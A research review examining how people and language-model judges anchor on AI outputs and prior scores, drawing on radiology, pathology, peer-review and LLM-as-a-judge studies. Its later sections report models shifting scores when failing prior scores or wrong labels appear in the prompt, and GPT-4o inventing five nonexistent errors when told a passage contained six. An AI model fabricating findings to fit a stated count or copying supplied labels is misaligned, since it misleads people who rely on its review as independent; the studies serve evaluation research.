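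*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this double counting in a theoretical model. It measures overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person's own expertise makes redundant. When overlap is moderate, a person can make worse decisions after seeing a weak AI's output than without it, even though the output contains real information.

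Radiologists seem both to give an AI's signal too little weight relative to their own and to treat it as independent of what they have already seen in the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues found this by comparing each radiologist's report with the probability that a reader who combined all the evidence correctly would give. The correct probability depends on how much the evidence overlaps. If a forecaster's own evidence puts a flood at 0.6, her odds are 1.5 to 1. A model output that, taken alone, multiplies these odds by three would raise them to 4.5 to 1, or about 0.82. But if the model relied partly on gauges she has already read, its output might only multiply her odds by 1.5, which gives 2.25 to 1, or about 0.69. The radiologists' average diagnostic quality did not improve with the AI's help, although the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026),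 another experiment on AI recommendations, also finds that people rely on them too little. Both studies measure numerical beliefs, so they don't show what happens to a confidence label.

The regression can give a positive b₂ even if the reviewer never saw the model's output. Suppose the output has a correlation of 0.8 with her considered view and the same spread. Suppose also that she rushes her first judgement, adding random error with a quarter of that view's variance. If her final estimate equals her considered view, b₂ will be about 0.33, because the first judgement records that view imperfectly and the output helps to predict what it misses. Agarwal and colleagues guard against such errors by using other radiologists' readings of the same case. An agency could instead hide the output in a random half of cases and check how much larger b₂ is when forecasters can see it.

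### When the judgement is a word

Anchoring in labels needs its own measure because "medium" can't be subtracted from "high" and the result divided by a difference in probability. A simple measure is the change in the share of "high" labels when an experimenter randomises the displayed number and keeps the evidence fixed. If 60 percent of reviewers write "high" when the file shows 0.88 and 35 percent do so when the same file shows 0.65, the higher number has raised the share of "high" labels by 25 percentage points.

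A shift in people's estimates cannot replace this measure. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007), irrelevant numbers strongly shifted numerical judgements but did not change treatment choices. A category may stay the same while the estimate behind it moves, or change when the estimate moves slightly and crosses a boundary.

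A prior question is whether people distinguish confidence from probability when they give both. If "confident" meant "probable" to most reviewers, a label that followed the number would reflect a misunderstanding of the form, not anchoring. *Medicine in words and numbers* (Witteman, Renooij and Koele, 2007) provides some evidence from a postal survey of Dutch general practitioners. The survey went to 300 randomly selected doctors, with no payment offered, and 86 (29 percent) completed it. The men who replied had practised for 19 years on average and the women for 15.

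Each doctor read 15 short descriptions of common medical situations. For 12 of them, the doctor marked a single probability on a line labelled with words, numbers or both. For all 15, the doctor also marked her confidence in her assessment on a line from 0 to 100 percent. The type of scale did not significantly affect either answer. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest of the averages for the three scales.

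| Description | Mean probability | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No. 9 | 14–17 | 86–89 |
| No. 5 | 40–47 | 63–73 |
| No. 11 | 41–49 | 72–76 |
| No. 14 | 85–94 | 92–93 |

For description 9, the doctors put the probability of the outcome at around 15 percent and were almost 90 percent confident in that estimate, so they clearly did not take confidence to mean a high probability. But the two answers were still related, because confidence rose toward both ends of the probability scale. Across the average answers to the twelve descriptions, confidence correlates at about 0.83 with the probability's distance from 50 percent, and at only about 0.41 with the probability itself.

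The survey does not show what caused that pattern. Perhaps the cases with extreme probabilities were the clear ones, and the doctors had good reason to be confident. Or perhaps marking a point near the end of one line encouraged them to do the same on the next. Witteman and colleagues showed the doctors no model output, so their results do not measure anchoring to it. The doctors also marked a line instead of choosing among labels, and those who answered an unpaid questionnaire about probability may be more comfortable with the subject than those who didn't.

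Reviewers may respond to how extreme a model's output is, writing "high confidence" at 0.95 and also at 0.03. If so, a test that only compares large outputs with small ones could find almost no effect. A better test includes outputs near 0, 0.5 and 1.

### An audit of 200 records

Most agencies have archived decision records long before they run an experiment. An auditor could, for example, select 200 flood records, 50 for each combination of strong or weak evidence and a model probability above or below 0.8. She would then count the "high confidence" labels in each group.

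| Evidence basis | "High" when the number is above 0.8 | "High" when the number is below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Weak | 35 of 50 (70%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The share of "high" labels differs by 50 percentage points with the number, across either row, and by 20 points with the evidence, down either column. These differences show only that the label varies with each, not that either causes the label to change. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the records are independent, the 95 percent interval is about 38 to 62 points for the number and about 8 to 32 points for the evidence.

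This is a good reason to worry about the labels, and a better one than the raw correlation, because the auditor compared records with similar evidence. But "strong" and "weak" are coarse categories. Suppose she did not record whether the rain radar was clear, and forecasters write "high" exactly when it is. If the radar was clear in 45, 20, 35 and 10 of the records in the four groups, the table would look the same even if no forecaster had looked at the model's output. This could easily happen, since a clear radar picture also helps the model reach a probability above 0.8.

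The comparison of 50 with 20 also depends on where she set the cutoffs for rating the evidence. If she had called the evidence weak only when every gauge was down, the evidence might have made a much larger difference. If she could see the model's output or the forecaster's label while rating the evidence, that may have influenced her ratings.

The averages can hide large differences between forecasters. Suppose half the forecasters always write "high" when the model's number is above 0.8 and never when it is below, while the other half ignore the number and write "high" for 80 percent of the strong cases and 40 percent of the weak ones. Averaging the two groups equally gives exactly the four percentages in the table. Retraining everyone would then waste half the effort, because only the first group copies the number. Sorting the records by forecaster would reveal this if each had handled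 enough cases.

Only a randomised display can account for the radar and anything else the auditor failed to record. One way is to show reviewers invented outputs, but the agency should do this only with old cases, since a false probability in a live flood could get somebody killed. Even with old cases, a change in confidence isn't always anchoring. A reviewer who sees 0.65 next to gauges that plainly point to a flood may lower her confidence because the model and the gauges conflict, which can be reasonable because consistency is part of the evidence basis.

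It is usually cleaner to keep the real output and randomise whether reviewers see it. Agarwal and colleagues did this with old patient cases. In one version of their experiment, radiologists read every case twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the AI's figure and once without. Their answers moved toward the figure when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so the gap seems to have been long enough to keep the first reading from influencing the second.

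The flood agency could have reviewers go through the 200 old files again, with the model's output hidden in a random half of the reviews. All reviewers would have the gauge readings, the radar picture and the model's test record. If the radar explains the whole pattern, reviews without the output should again produce about 45, 20, 35 and 10 "high" labels per 50. If half the forecasters had been copying the number, and judge like their colleagues when it is hidden, the counts should be near 40, 40, 20 and 20.

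In that second case, seeing a large number would have raised the count for weak evidence from 20 to 35. Some increase might be justified if the model had used evidence that the reviewers lacked, but here every reviewer had its inputs. Seeing a smaller number would also have been harmful, because it would have cut the count for strong evidence from 40 to 20. This loss is easy to overlook because people seldom complain about cautious labels. But those labels would still mislead an emergency manager, who might spend time checking gauges that were working.

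## How far do people's confidence ratings follow a model's output?

Researchers have tested parts of what the flood agency would need to know, mostly with doctors as the reviewers. Participants rated how sure they were of being right, as a percentage or as a score such as 4 out of 5. A confidence label should instead report how good the evidence is, so these results apply to labels only indirectly.

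People's confidence can follow a model in two ways. Their general level of confidence may drift toward the model's over many cases, or their confidence may rise and fall with the model's output from case to case. Flood forecasters whose confidence had drifted upward would file too many "high" labels, while forecasters who followed the model case by case would file labels that repeat the model's number recorded beside them.

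### A drift that outlasted the AI

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants read eight facts about each stranger, including age, occupation, years of education and weekly working hours, then used a slider to give an answer and a confidence between 51 and 100 percent. They did this for 120 strangers, in three stages of 40. In the middle stage, an AI system also gave a prediction and a confidence for each case. Its predictions were right in 32 of the 40 cases (80 percent) and its confidence averaged 80.4 percent, so it was close to well calibrated.

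Li and colleagues measured how far each participant's average confidence was from 80.4 in each stage. The distance was 0.42 standard deviations smaller in the middle stage than in the first. In the last stage, when participants no longer had the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in the first. Participants were right about 64 percent of the time, and this did not change significantly between stages, so better accuracy does not explain their increased confidence.

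On every task in the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's figures, so the AI's confidence about a stranger could not affect the participant's rating for that stranger. Any influence must have come from earlier cases. A forecaster who writes down her first judgement before opening the model's file could be influenced in the same way. If she has worked for a season with a model whose outputs are usually close to 0 or 1, her idea of a normal level of confidence may already have shifted.

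A random half of the participants learned after each task whether they had been right. Among those who got no feedback, the distance between their confidence and the AI's shrank by 0.53 standard deviations in the middle stage and was still 0.41 below its starting value in the last. Among those who got feedback, it shrank by 0.32 in the middle stage, and in the last it no longer differed significantly from its starting value. Li and colleagues suggest that feedback pulled people's confidence toward their own accuracy, which was well below the AI's confidence.

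They also varied the AI's role. It advised some participants and acted as an equal partner to others, while a third group only watched it decide. The role did not significantly affect the drift.

The main weakness is that every participant saw the AI in the middle stage, and its average confidence was always 80.4 percent. Even in that stage, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident on average than the AI, so anything that made people generally more confident, such as having already done forty of these tasks, would also have brought most of them closer to 80.4. Li and colleagues point out that a general rise cannot explain why some participants who started above the AI came down. That could also be chance, since people with an unusually high first average tend to score lower on a second measurement anyway. The effect of feedback doesn't settle the matter either, because people who keep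 learning that they were wrong will probably report lower confidence, whatever was raising it.

Adding a second AI with an average confidence of about 65 percent would have made the experiment a much better test. If participants who worked with that AI had become less confident while the others became more confident, practice could not have explained the changes. The experiment makes it plausible that participants' confidence drifted toward the AI's, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the drift. Because it compares averages, it also can't show whether a participant was more confident in the cases where the AI was more confident.

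### What the drift does to calibration

Li and colleagues measured calibration with a standard score, the *expected calibration error*. They sorted each participant's answers into four bands of confidence and calculated the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band. The score is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Suppose a participant gives 20 answers at 60 percent confidence and gets 12 right, then gives 20 at 90 percent and gets 14 right. The gaps are 0 and 20 percentage points, so the error is 10 points.

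In the middle stage, 201 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Among them, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors (a correlation of −0.80 between distance and error, with accuracy held fixed). This is almost a matter of arithmetic, since a person who is right 64 percent of the time and moves from 74 to 78 percent confidence gets closer to the AI's confidence but further from her own accuracy. Among the 25 participants who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, being closer to it went with better calibration. So whether moving toward the AI's confidence does harm depends on people's starting confidence and their accuracy.

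Confidence may also have become a poorer guide to participants' accuracy. In the first stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation was 0.06 in the middle stage and 0.03 in the last, neither significantly different from zero. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the correlation was small to begin with and correlations among 270 people have a margin of error of about 0.12 either way.

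The loss would matter most where a rule uses confidence to choose between a person and a machine. When the AI acted as a partner, the final answer came from whichever had reported higher confidence, the participant or the AI. In that version, participants with larger calibration errors tended to have less accurate final answers (a correlation of −0.43). Li and colleagues did not assign people to good or bad calibration, so other differences between participants may explain part of this correlation.

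### Confidence in a decision made with the AI

Ninety participants used the AI as an adviser. After seeing its prediction and confidence, they gave a final answer and rated their confidence in it. Their average confidence was 7.9 points away from the AI's 80.4 for their first answers and 3.0 points away for their final answers.

It looks as though they copied the AI's confidence, but good reasoning would have produced much the same result. Somebody who always adopts the AI's answer will be right 80 percent of the time, and her confidence should then average 80 percent. The same holds for somebody who weighs the AI's answer against her own. If she is right 64 percent of the time, the AI is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right when they agree is

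(0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.20) = 0.512 / 0.584, or about 0.88.

When she and the AI disagree, the AI is right about 69 percent of the time, so she should switch to its answer and report 69 percent confidence. Across all cases, her confidence again averages 80 percent.

Participants' first answers agreed with the AI's in at least 69 percent of cases, more than the 58 percent expected if the answers were independent. Participants and the AI probably relied on many of the same facts, so agreement should have raised participants' confidence less than it would have if the answers were independent. Confidence was nearer to the AI's average when the final answer matched the AI's (3.3 points away) than when it did not (6.8 points). This too would happen without anchoring, because a person who overrules a fairly accurate adviser has reason to report a different level of confidence.

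To find anchoring in final decisions, an experimenter would need an AI that gives 80 percent confidence but is right less than 80 percent of the time, and participants who have some way to notice the difference.

### More confidence in the same diagnosis

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents in Romania read the mammograms of 223 breasts, for a total of 2,230 readings. The residents had 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience. For each breast, they chose one of five categories from BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious an image looks, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they read the same images again. This time they also saw an AI system's verdict, given as "no findings" or as "low", "medium" or "high" suspicion rather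 than as a number. They could also see their own earlier category and confidence rating, and could keep or change either.

The residents changed their confidence rating in 19.2 percent of readings and the BI-RADS category in 9.7 percent. They raised their confidence in 372 readings and lowered it in 57, and the share of readings with confidence ratings of 4 or 5 rose from 70 to 81 percent. In 325 readings, they changed their confidence, usually upward, but not their diagnosis.

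Their diagnoses did not improve to match. Exact agreement with two expert radiologists went from 46.6 to 47.6 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The residents did make one important improvement. When the experts placed a breast in the top two categories of suspicion, residents agreed in 82 percent of readings with the AI's help, up from 72 percent. Both comparisons use the experts' opinion as the standard, not biopsy results.

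If confidence followed the AI's output case by case, it should have changed more often with some verdicts than with others. Cîrlig and colleagues report how many readings changed at all and how many changed category. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of readings in which only the confidence changed.

| AI verdict | Readings | Category changed | Only confidence changed |
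|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 5.4% | 13.7% |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 17.6% | 14.9% |
| High suspicion | 330 | 20.0% | 17.3% |

Residents changed the category almost four times as often beside "high suspicion" as beside "no findings", and nearly always in the direction of the verdict. Beside "high suspicion", 63 of 66 changes were upward. Beside "no findings", 67 of 79 were downward. Changes in confidence alone were about equally common whatever the AI's verdict. (Among readings that kept their category, the share runs from 14 to 22 percent, which is still a narrow range.)

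Perhaps any verdict that fitted a resident's first answer was reassuring, whether "no findings" or "high suspicion". But the residents might also have become surer by looking at each image a second time, which would also produce an even pattern. The study cannot separate these explanations because no group reread the images without the AI. Cîrlig and colleagues acknowledge this and do not attribute the rise in confidence to the AI alone.

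Whenever the residents changed something, they had to choose a reason from a short list. For changes in confidence alone, they chose "trust in AI over initial judgment" in 271 of 325 cases, and said that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked in only 18. For changes of category, they chose the two reasons about equally often. Noticing a new spot on the image improves the evidence basis in a way that trusting the AI does not. But the list had only one other option, "other/unclear". A resident who had looked again and still agreed with herself had no suitable reason to choose, so the count of 271 is probably too high.

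Residents were most likely to change something when they had been unsure. They did so in 77 percent of the readings they had first rated 1 for confidence, and in 5 percent of those they had rated 5. Some of this gap exists because a rating of 5 cannot go higher.

The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues studied also reported more confidence, rating it at 3.30 out of 5 on average when they worked alone and 3.64 when they judged the same images again with an AI's help. That experiment had no second round without the AI either.

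### Does a surer AI make doctors surer?

An older study comes closest to testing whether confidence follows the model's output from case to case. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to decide whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The clinicians judged the same 15 images in several rounds, at least two weeks apart, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

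In one round, clinicians saw only the AI's diagnosis. In the next, they also saw which features of the lesion it had detected and whether it had found "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" of each. Chanda and colleagues classed the AI's output for an image as certain if it had strong evidence of at least one feature. They could then compare clinicians' confidence for certain and uncertain outputs in both rounds, though only the second round showed clinicians the difference.

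| What clinicians saw | Mean confidence, AI certain | Mean confidence, AI uncertain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 7.54 | 7.47 | 0.07 |
| Diagnosis, features and strength of evidence | 7.82 | 7.69 | 0.13 |

When clinicians could see the AI's certainty, they were 0.13 points more confident on a ten-point scale when it was high, a statistically significant difference. When they could not see it, the difference was still 0.07 points, perhaps because images that were easy for the AI were also easy for people. That leaves about 0.06 points for the display to explain. The 0.07-point difference was not significant, but this does not show that the two differences reliably differ from each other, and Chanda and colleagues do not report a test of that.

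Confidence rose more between the two rounds, by 0.28 points when the AI was certain and 0.22 when it was not. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.3 to 73.2 percent. Like the residents, people became more confident after receiving more help, and the increase was nearly as large when the help came with a warning that the evidence was weak. An emergency manager might reasonably find this more troubling than if people had closely copied the model's confidence. If the forecaster's confidence rises even when the model's output is marked as uncertain, her label can hide a warning that the model's developers provided.

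The design limits what these figures can show. The AI's certainty depended on the images and was not randomly assigned. All clinicians went through the rounds in the same order, so by the later round most were seeing each lesion for the third time. The features appeared together with the certainty, and explanations may affect confidence on their own. Clinicians may also have taken little notice of the difference between "strong" and "some", and might have responded more to 95 and 60 percent. They took part in 2022 with an image classifier of that period, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how doctors respond to current systems.

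### Estimates under time pressure

A model's figure for each case affects people's estimates much more clearly than it affects these confidence ratings. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images, they worked against a ten-second countdown.

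In the regression that predicts the final estimate, the first judgement had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. These weights describe estimates of tumour cells, not confidence.

Rosbach and colleagues treat a positive weight as evidence of anchoring, but some of that weight may have been justified, since the experts' estimates improved on average with the AI. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

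The larger weight under time pressure may also have been justified. The experts made worse estimates on their own when hurried, and the best weight on a model rises as the reviewer's own errors grow. Suppose that 0.41 was the right weight without the countdown, that the experts' and the AI's errors were independent, and that the AI was equally accurate on both sets of images. The experts' error variance grew by a factor of about (15.3/13.6)², or 1.27, so the best weight under pressure would be about 0.47, close to the 0.48 that Rosbach and colleagues found. Nobody knows whether 0.41 was right, so this does not show that the experts weighted the AI correctly, but a heavier weight under pressure is not in itself a sign of bias.

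The evidence of harm is better in individual cases. Laboratories need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25 percent of a sample, because one common DNA test requires that many. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's figure also lay. In 29, the AI's figure led an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. So although the AI reduced the average error, it did slightly more harm than good at the threshold on which a decision depends. The experts also gave some weight to the AI's figure when it was further from the truth than their own first judgement, though less than at other times. They may not have been able to tell when the AI's figure was worse.

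Experts who were more confident in their assisted estimates had moved further toward the AI's figure. Reliance, measured from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it), was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence. It was slightly lower when experts were more confident in their first, unaided estimate. It isn't clear whether moving toward the AI made people confident or whether they moved because something in the image had convinced them the AI was right. Either way, decision records written under these conditions would tend to show high confidence in estimates close to the model's.

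### Reviewers and their own first scores

When the Romanian residents reread the mammograms, they could see both the AI's verdict and their own earlier ratings, and either could have anchored their new ratings. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, tested the effect of an earlier rating without AI.

Liu and colleagues recruited 108 computer science researchers, nearly all of them doctoral students, to review a fake paper written for the study. A random half read it with an animated chart in which the paper's method raised an outcome from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. For the other half, the animation was stuck on its first frame, where the outcome reached only 2.23. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter acted surprised that they had seen no animation, blamed a technical fault, and asked them to reload the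 page and revise their review. Reviewers had no reason to mark the paper down for the fault, because its authors hadn't caused it.

If reviewers anchor on their own first scores, their revised scores should stay below those of the group that saw the working chart from the start.

| Score | First, with the frozen chart | Revised | Working chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
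| Evaluation of results (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores ended up close to those of the working-chart group, and Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring. They compare the groups by the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer from the working-chart group gave a higher score than a randomly chosen one from the frozen-chart group, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no difference. For the overall score, this probability was 0.59 before the revision and 0.50 after it.

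With only 54 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. For the overall score, the 95 percent interval around the final 0.50 runs from 0.40 to 0.61. That range includes the 0.59 from before the revision, so reviewers may have closed the gap entirely or closed very little of it. The result for the evaluation score is firmer, because the initial probability of 0.64 lies above the interval after revision, which runs from 0.38 to 0.59. Among the 13 reviewers in each group who had little confidence in their own review, the revised overall scores stayed lower, but these groups are too small to support a conclusion.

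Of the 54 reviewers who saw the corrected chart, 39 did not change their overall score. This may suggest anchoring but does not prove it, because the comparison group shows that many reviewers may not have thought the better result deserved a higher overall score. Authors who complain that reviewers ignore their replies often have little more evidence than an unchanged score. A score that moves toward a model's output does not prove anchoring either.

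The trial does not show that people can resist a model's number, because its reviewers had produced the anchor themselves and were then told plainly that the page behind it had been faulty. A model's output comes from outside and usually carries real information, and often nobody knows in which cases it is wrong. The scores also rated a paper's quality, not anyone's confidence. The trial more closely resembles the case of a forecaster who has already written "high confidence" and then learns that two gauges had been down all along. If she behaves like these reviewers, she will probably revise the label. However, the reviewers only had to raise a score, and admitting to less confidence than before may be harder.

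## Do language models acting as reviewers follow earlier scores too?

An agency could have a language model do the second review of a flood record instead of a person. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores or classifies work in place of a human reviewer. It usually carries nothing over from one case to the next, so an earlier score can reach it only if the surrounding software puts that score in the prompt, the text the judge receives with each request. This happens easily. The software may send a revised draft back with its previous score, a classifier may pass its label to a later stage along with the case, or a judge may receive its own rating from an earlier round.

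LLM judges are easier to test than people because researchers can submit the same text with and without an earlier score as often as they like, and the judge has no memory of the first reading.

### A random score in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, ran this test with eight models as judges and 20 fixed texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. They had another model write the texts to be decent but unexceptional. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

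In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and a scoring guide. The second condition added a notice that the text was a revision. The third also added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under 4. They used only failing scores because accepted work would not normally be reviewed again. Each model received each text 100 times in each condition at each of four settings for output randomness. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

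The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
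| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven models gave reliably lower scores when the prompt contained the metadata, although for two of them the difference was very small. The drop averaged about 0.3 points for creative writing, factual answers and summaries, but only 0.05 for code review. The intervals are wide for 185,271 responses because the responses cover only 20 texts. Having a model score the same text hundreds of times gives a precise estimate for that text but little information about how it would score others.

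The prior scores contained no information about quality, but the prompt presented them as genuine. If a colleague really had given a text 2 out of 5, a sensible reviewer might lower her own score a little in case he had noticed a fault she had missed. The experiment therefore shows that the judges' scores were not independent, which matters to anyone who counts them as a second opinion, but it doesn't show how much harm real earlier scores would do.

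### A note that matters more than its number

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, averages its own score with an earlier one. If it did, an earlier score of 3.9 should lower the result much less than a score of 1. For one piece of creative writing, the mean score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the full metadata. The probability that the score would begin with the digit 5 fell from 0.93 to almost zero, and the drop was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9.

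The usual measures of anchoring, the anchoring index and the weight on the model, would miss such an effect. Both depend on the size of the number, so they would be close to zero here even though the metadata had lowered the score by more than half a point. To detect the effect, an auditor needs some cases with no earlier score.

The pattern did not hold equally across models and texts. Llama-3.2-3B showed it weakly, and two larger Llama models hardly responded to the metadata. Even for GPT-4.1, it depended on the text. On a summary that the researchers used for another test, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27. A straight line with that slope gives a new score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1. After a prior score of 3.9, it gives 4.2, nearly the 4.25 that the summary received without metadata.

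Besides the prior score, the third condition added an attempt count and changed the prompt's layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues had no version with an irrelevant number in the same place, so they cannot say which part of the metadata lowered the scores. Every prior score was below 4, so the metadata also always implied that an earlier version had failed, and the models may have responded to that failure rather than to the number. The experiment does not show whether a prior score of 4.8 would raise a judge's score, the effect that would produce too many "high confidence" labels.

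### Wrong labels in a compliance check

A second experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues is closer to the flood record because it used categories, like the record's confidence labels. They used 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting from its approved purpose, or prohibited. An older classifier had got 219 right and 222 wrong.

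GPT-4.1 first reviewed the 222 errors. It corrected 48 of them (21.6 percent) without metadata, 51 with only a revision notice, and 25 (11.3 percent) when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. The revision notice therefore does not explain the drop. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label as the classifier in 181 cases when the label was in the prompt, but it had also done so in 146 cases without seeing the label. An auditor who saw only the figure of 181 would greatly overestimate the copying, since most of the matches were shared mistakes.

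The researchers invented a wrong label for each of the 219 cases that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these cases correctly without metadata. When the prompt included the wrong label, GPT-4.1 switched to that label in 17 of the 167 cases (10.2 percent).

The prompt never contained a correct label, so the experiment measures the harm from bad labels but not any benefit from good ones, which could be considerable. Working alone, GPT-4.1 matched the human labels in 215 of the 441 cases, about as often as the classifier it was checking, so it would have some reason to take the classifier's label into account. But if it does, an agency should not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

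### Telling the judge to ignore it

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried adding two things to the model's prompt, an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring and a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notices.

On the GPT-4.1 summary, neither step-by-step reasoning nor the warning reduced the drop in the mean score. The metadata lowered it by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. The warning did stop the size of the prior score from affecting the new score, which was about the same after a prior score of 1 as after 3.9. Step-by-step reasoning made the size of the prior score matter almost twice as much as it did with the ordinary prompt.

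The compliance cases gave a different result.

| Addition to the prompt | Old errors corrected: no label → wrong label | Accuracy where the classifier was right: no label → wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% |
| Warning | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% |

With the warning, a wrong label caused no net loss of accuracy in the second group, though 7 of 163 correct judgements still changed to the supplied error. With step-by-step reasoning, 20 of 149 did. In the first group, both additions doubled the number of corrections that GPT-4.1 made when given a wrong label, but the label still had an effect. It lowered the correction rate by 14 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 10 for the ordinary prompt and 7 for the warning.

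The warning is easy to add and may be worth trying, but an agency would have to test it on its own task. When the judge doesn't need the earlier score, leaving it out of the prompt is more dependable.

### Newer models

All eight judges date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released several generations of stronger models. Experiments on the newer models have tested related effects, but not this one.

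Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the language errors in 123 passages. One prompt overstated the number of errors in a passage by two, and another understated it by two. The stated counts therefore differed by 4, and the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors under the first prompt than under the second, which is an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. The index was about 0.05 or less for the two Gemini models, but they reported too few errors under every prompt, so they may not be more resistant to anchoring in general.

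Yang points out that the models may have been following instructions, since the prompt told them to find a stated number of errors, but this behavior is still bad in a reviewer. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more. In another test, on 83 of the passages, stating the true number raised the models' average score for counting by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their score for corrections by only 0.04. Someone who checked only the counts would have thought the proofreading had improved.

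*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer still. The models searched small collections of invented documents for the answer to a question. When a document supporting the wrong answer appeared before the one supporting the right answer in the search results, wrong answers rose by 26 percentage points for Opus 5 and by 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full at the start, they found no such effect for either model. The experiment tested the order of documents rather than the influence of earlier scores, but it is a reason not to assume that stronger models are free of the problem.

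LLM judges also differ in which direction their ratings shift. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models rate identical answers with and without seeing what six named people had supposedly said about the question. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, one model tended to give higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and the sixth hardly changed. An agency that replaces its LLM judge therefore can't assume that test results from the old judge apply to the new one.

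### What a model's stated confidence reports

A language model can also supply the confidence statement itself when asked how sure it is of an answer. Researchers call this *verbal confidence*. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), models chose from ten classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. These classes are likelihood terms for whether the answer is correct. The models did not rate an evidence basis, so verbal confidence of this kind is not a confidence label, even when it uses similar words.

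In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined where a model's confidence rating comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. A model processes text piece by piece, with internal activity at each position. The researchers copied the activity from the position just after the answer in a low-confidence case to the same position in a high-confidence case. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. When they stopped the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, the rating changed no more often than in a control test. The model had apparently formed its assessment right after the answer, before the request for a rating, and retrieved it later.

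That assessment contains more than the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Those probabilities explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal activity after the answer explained 38 percent. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the assessment as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

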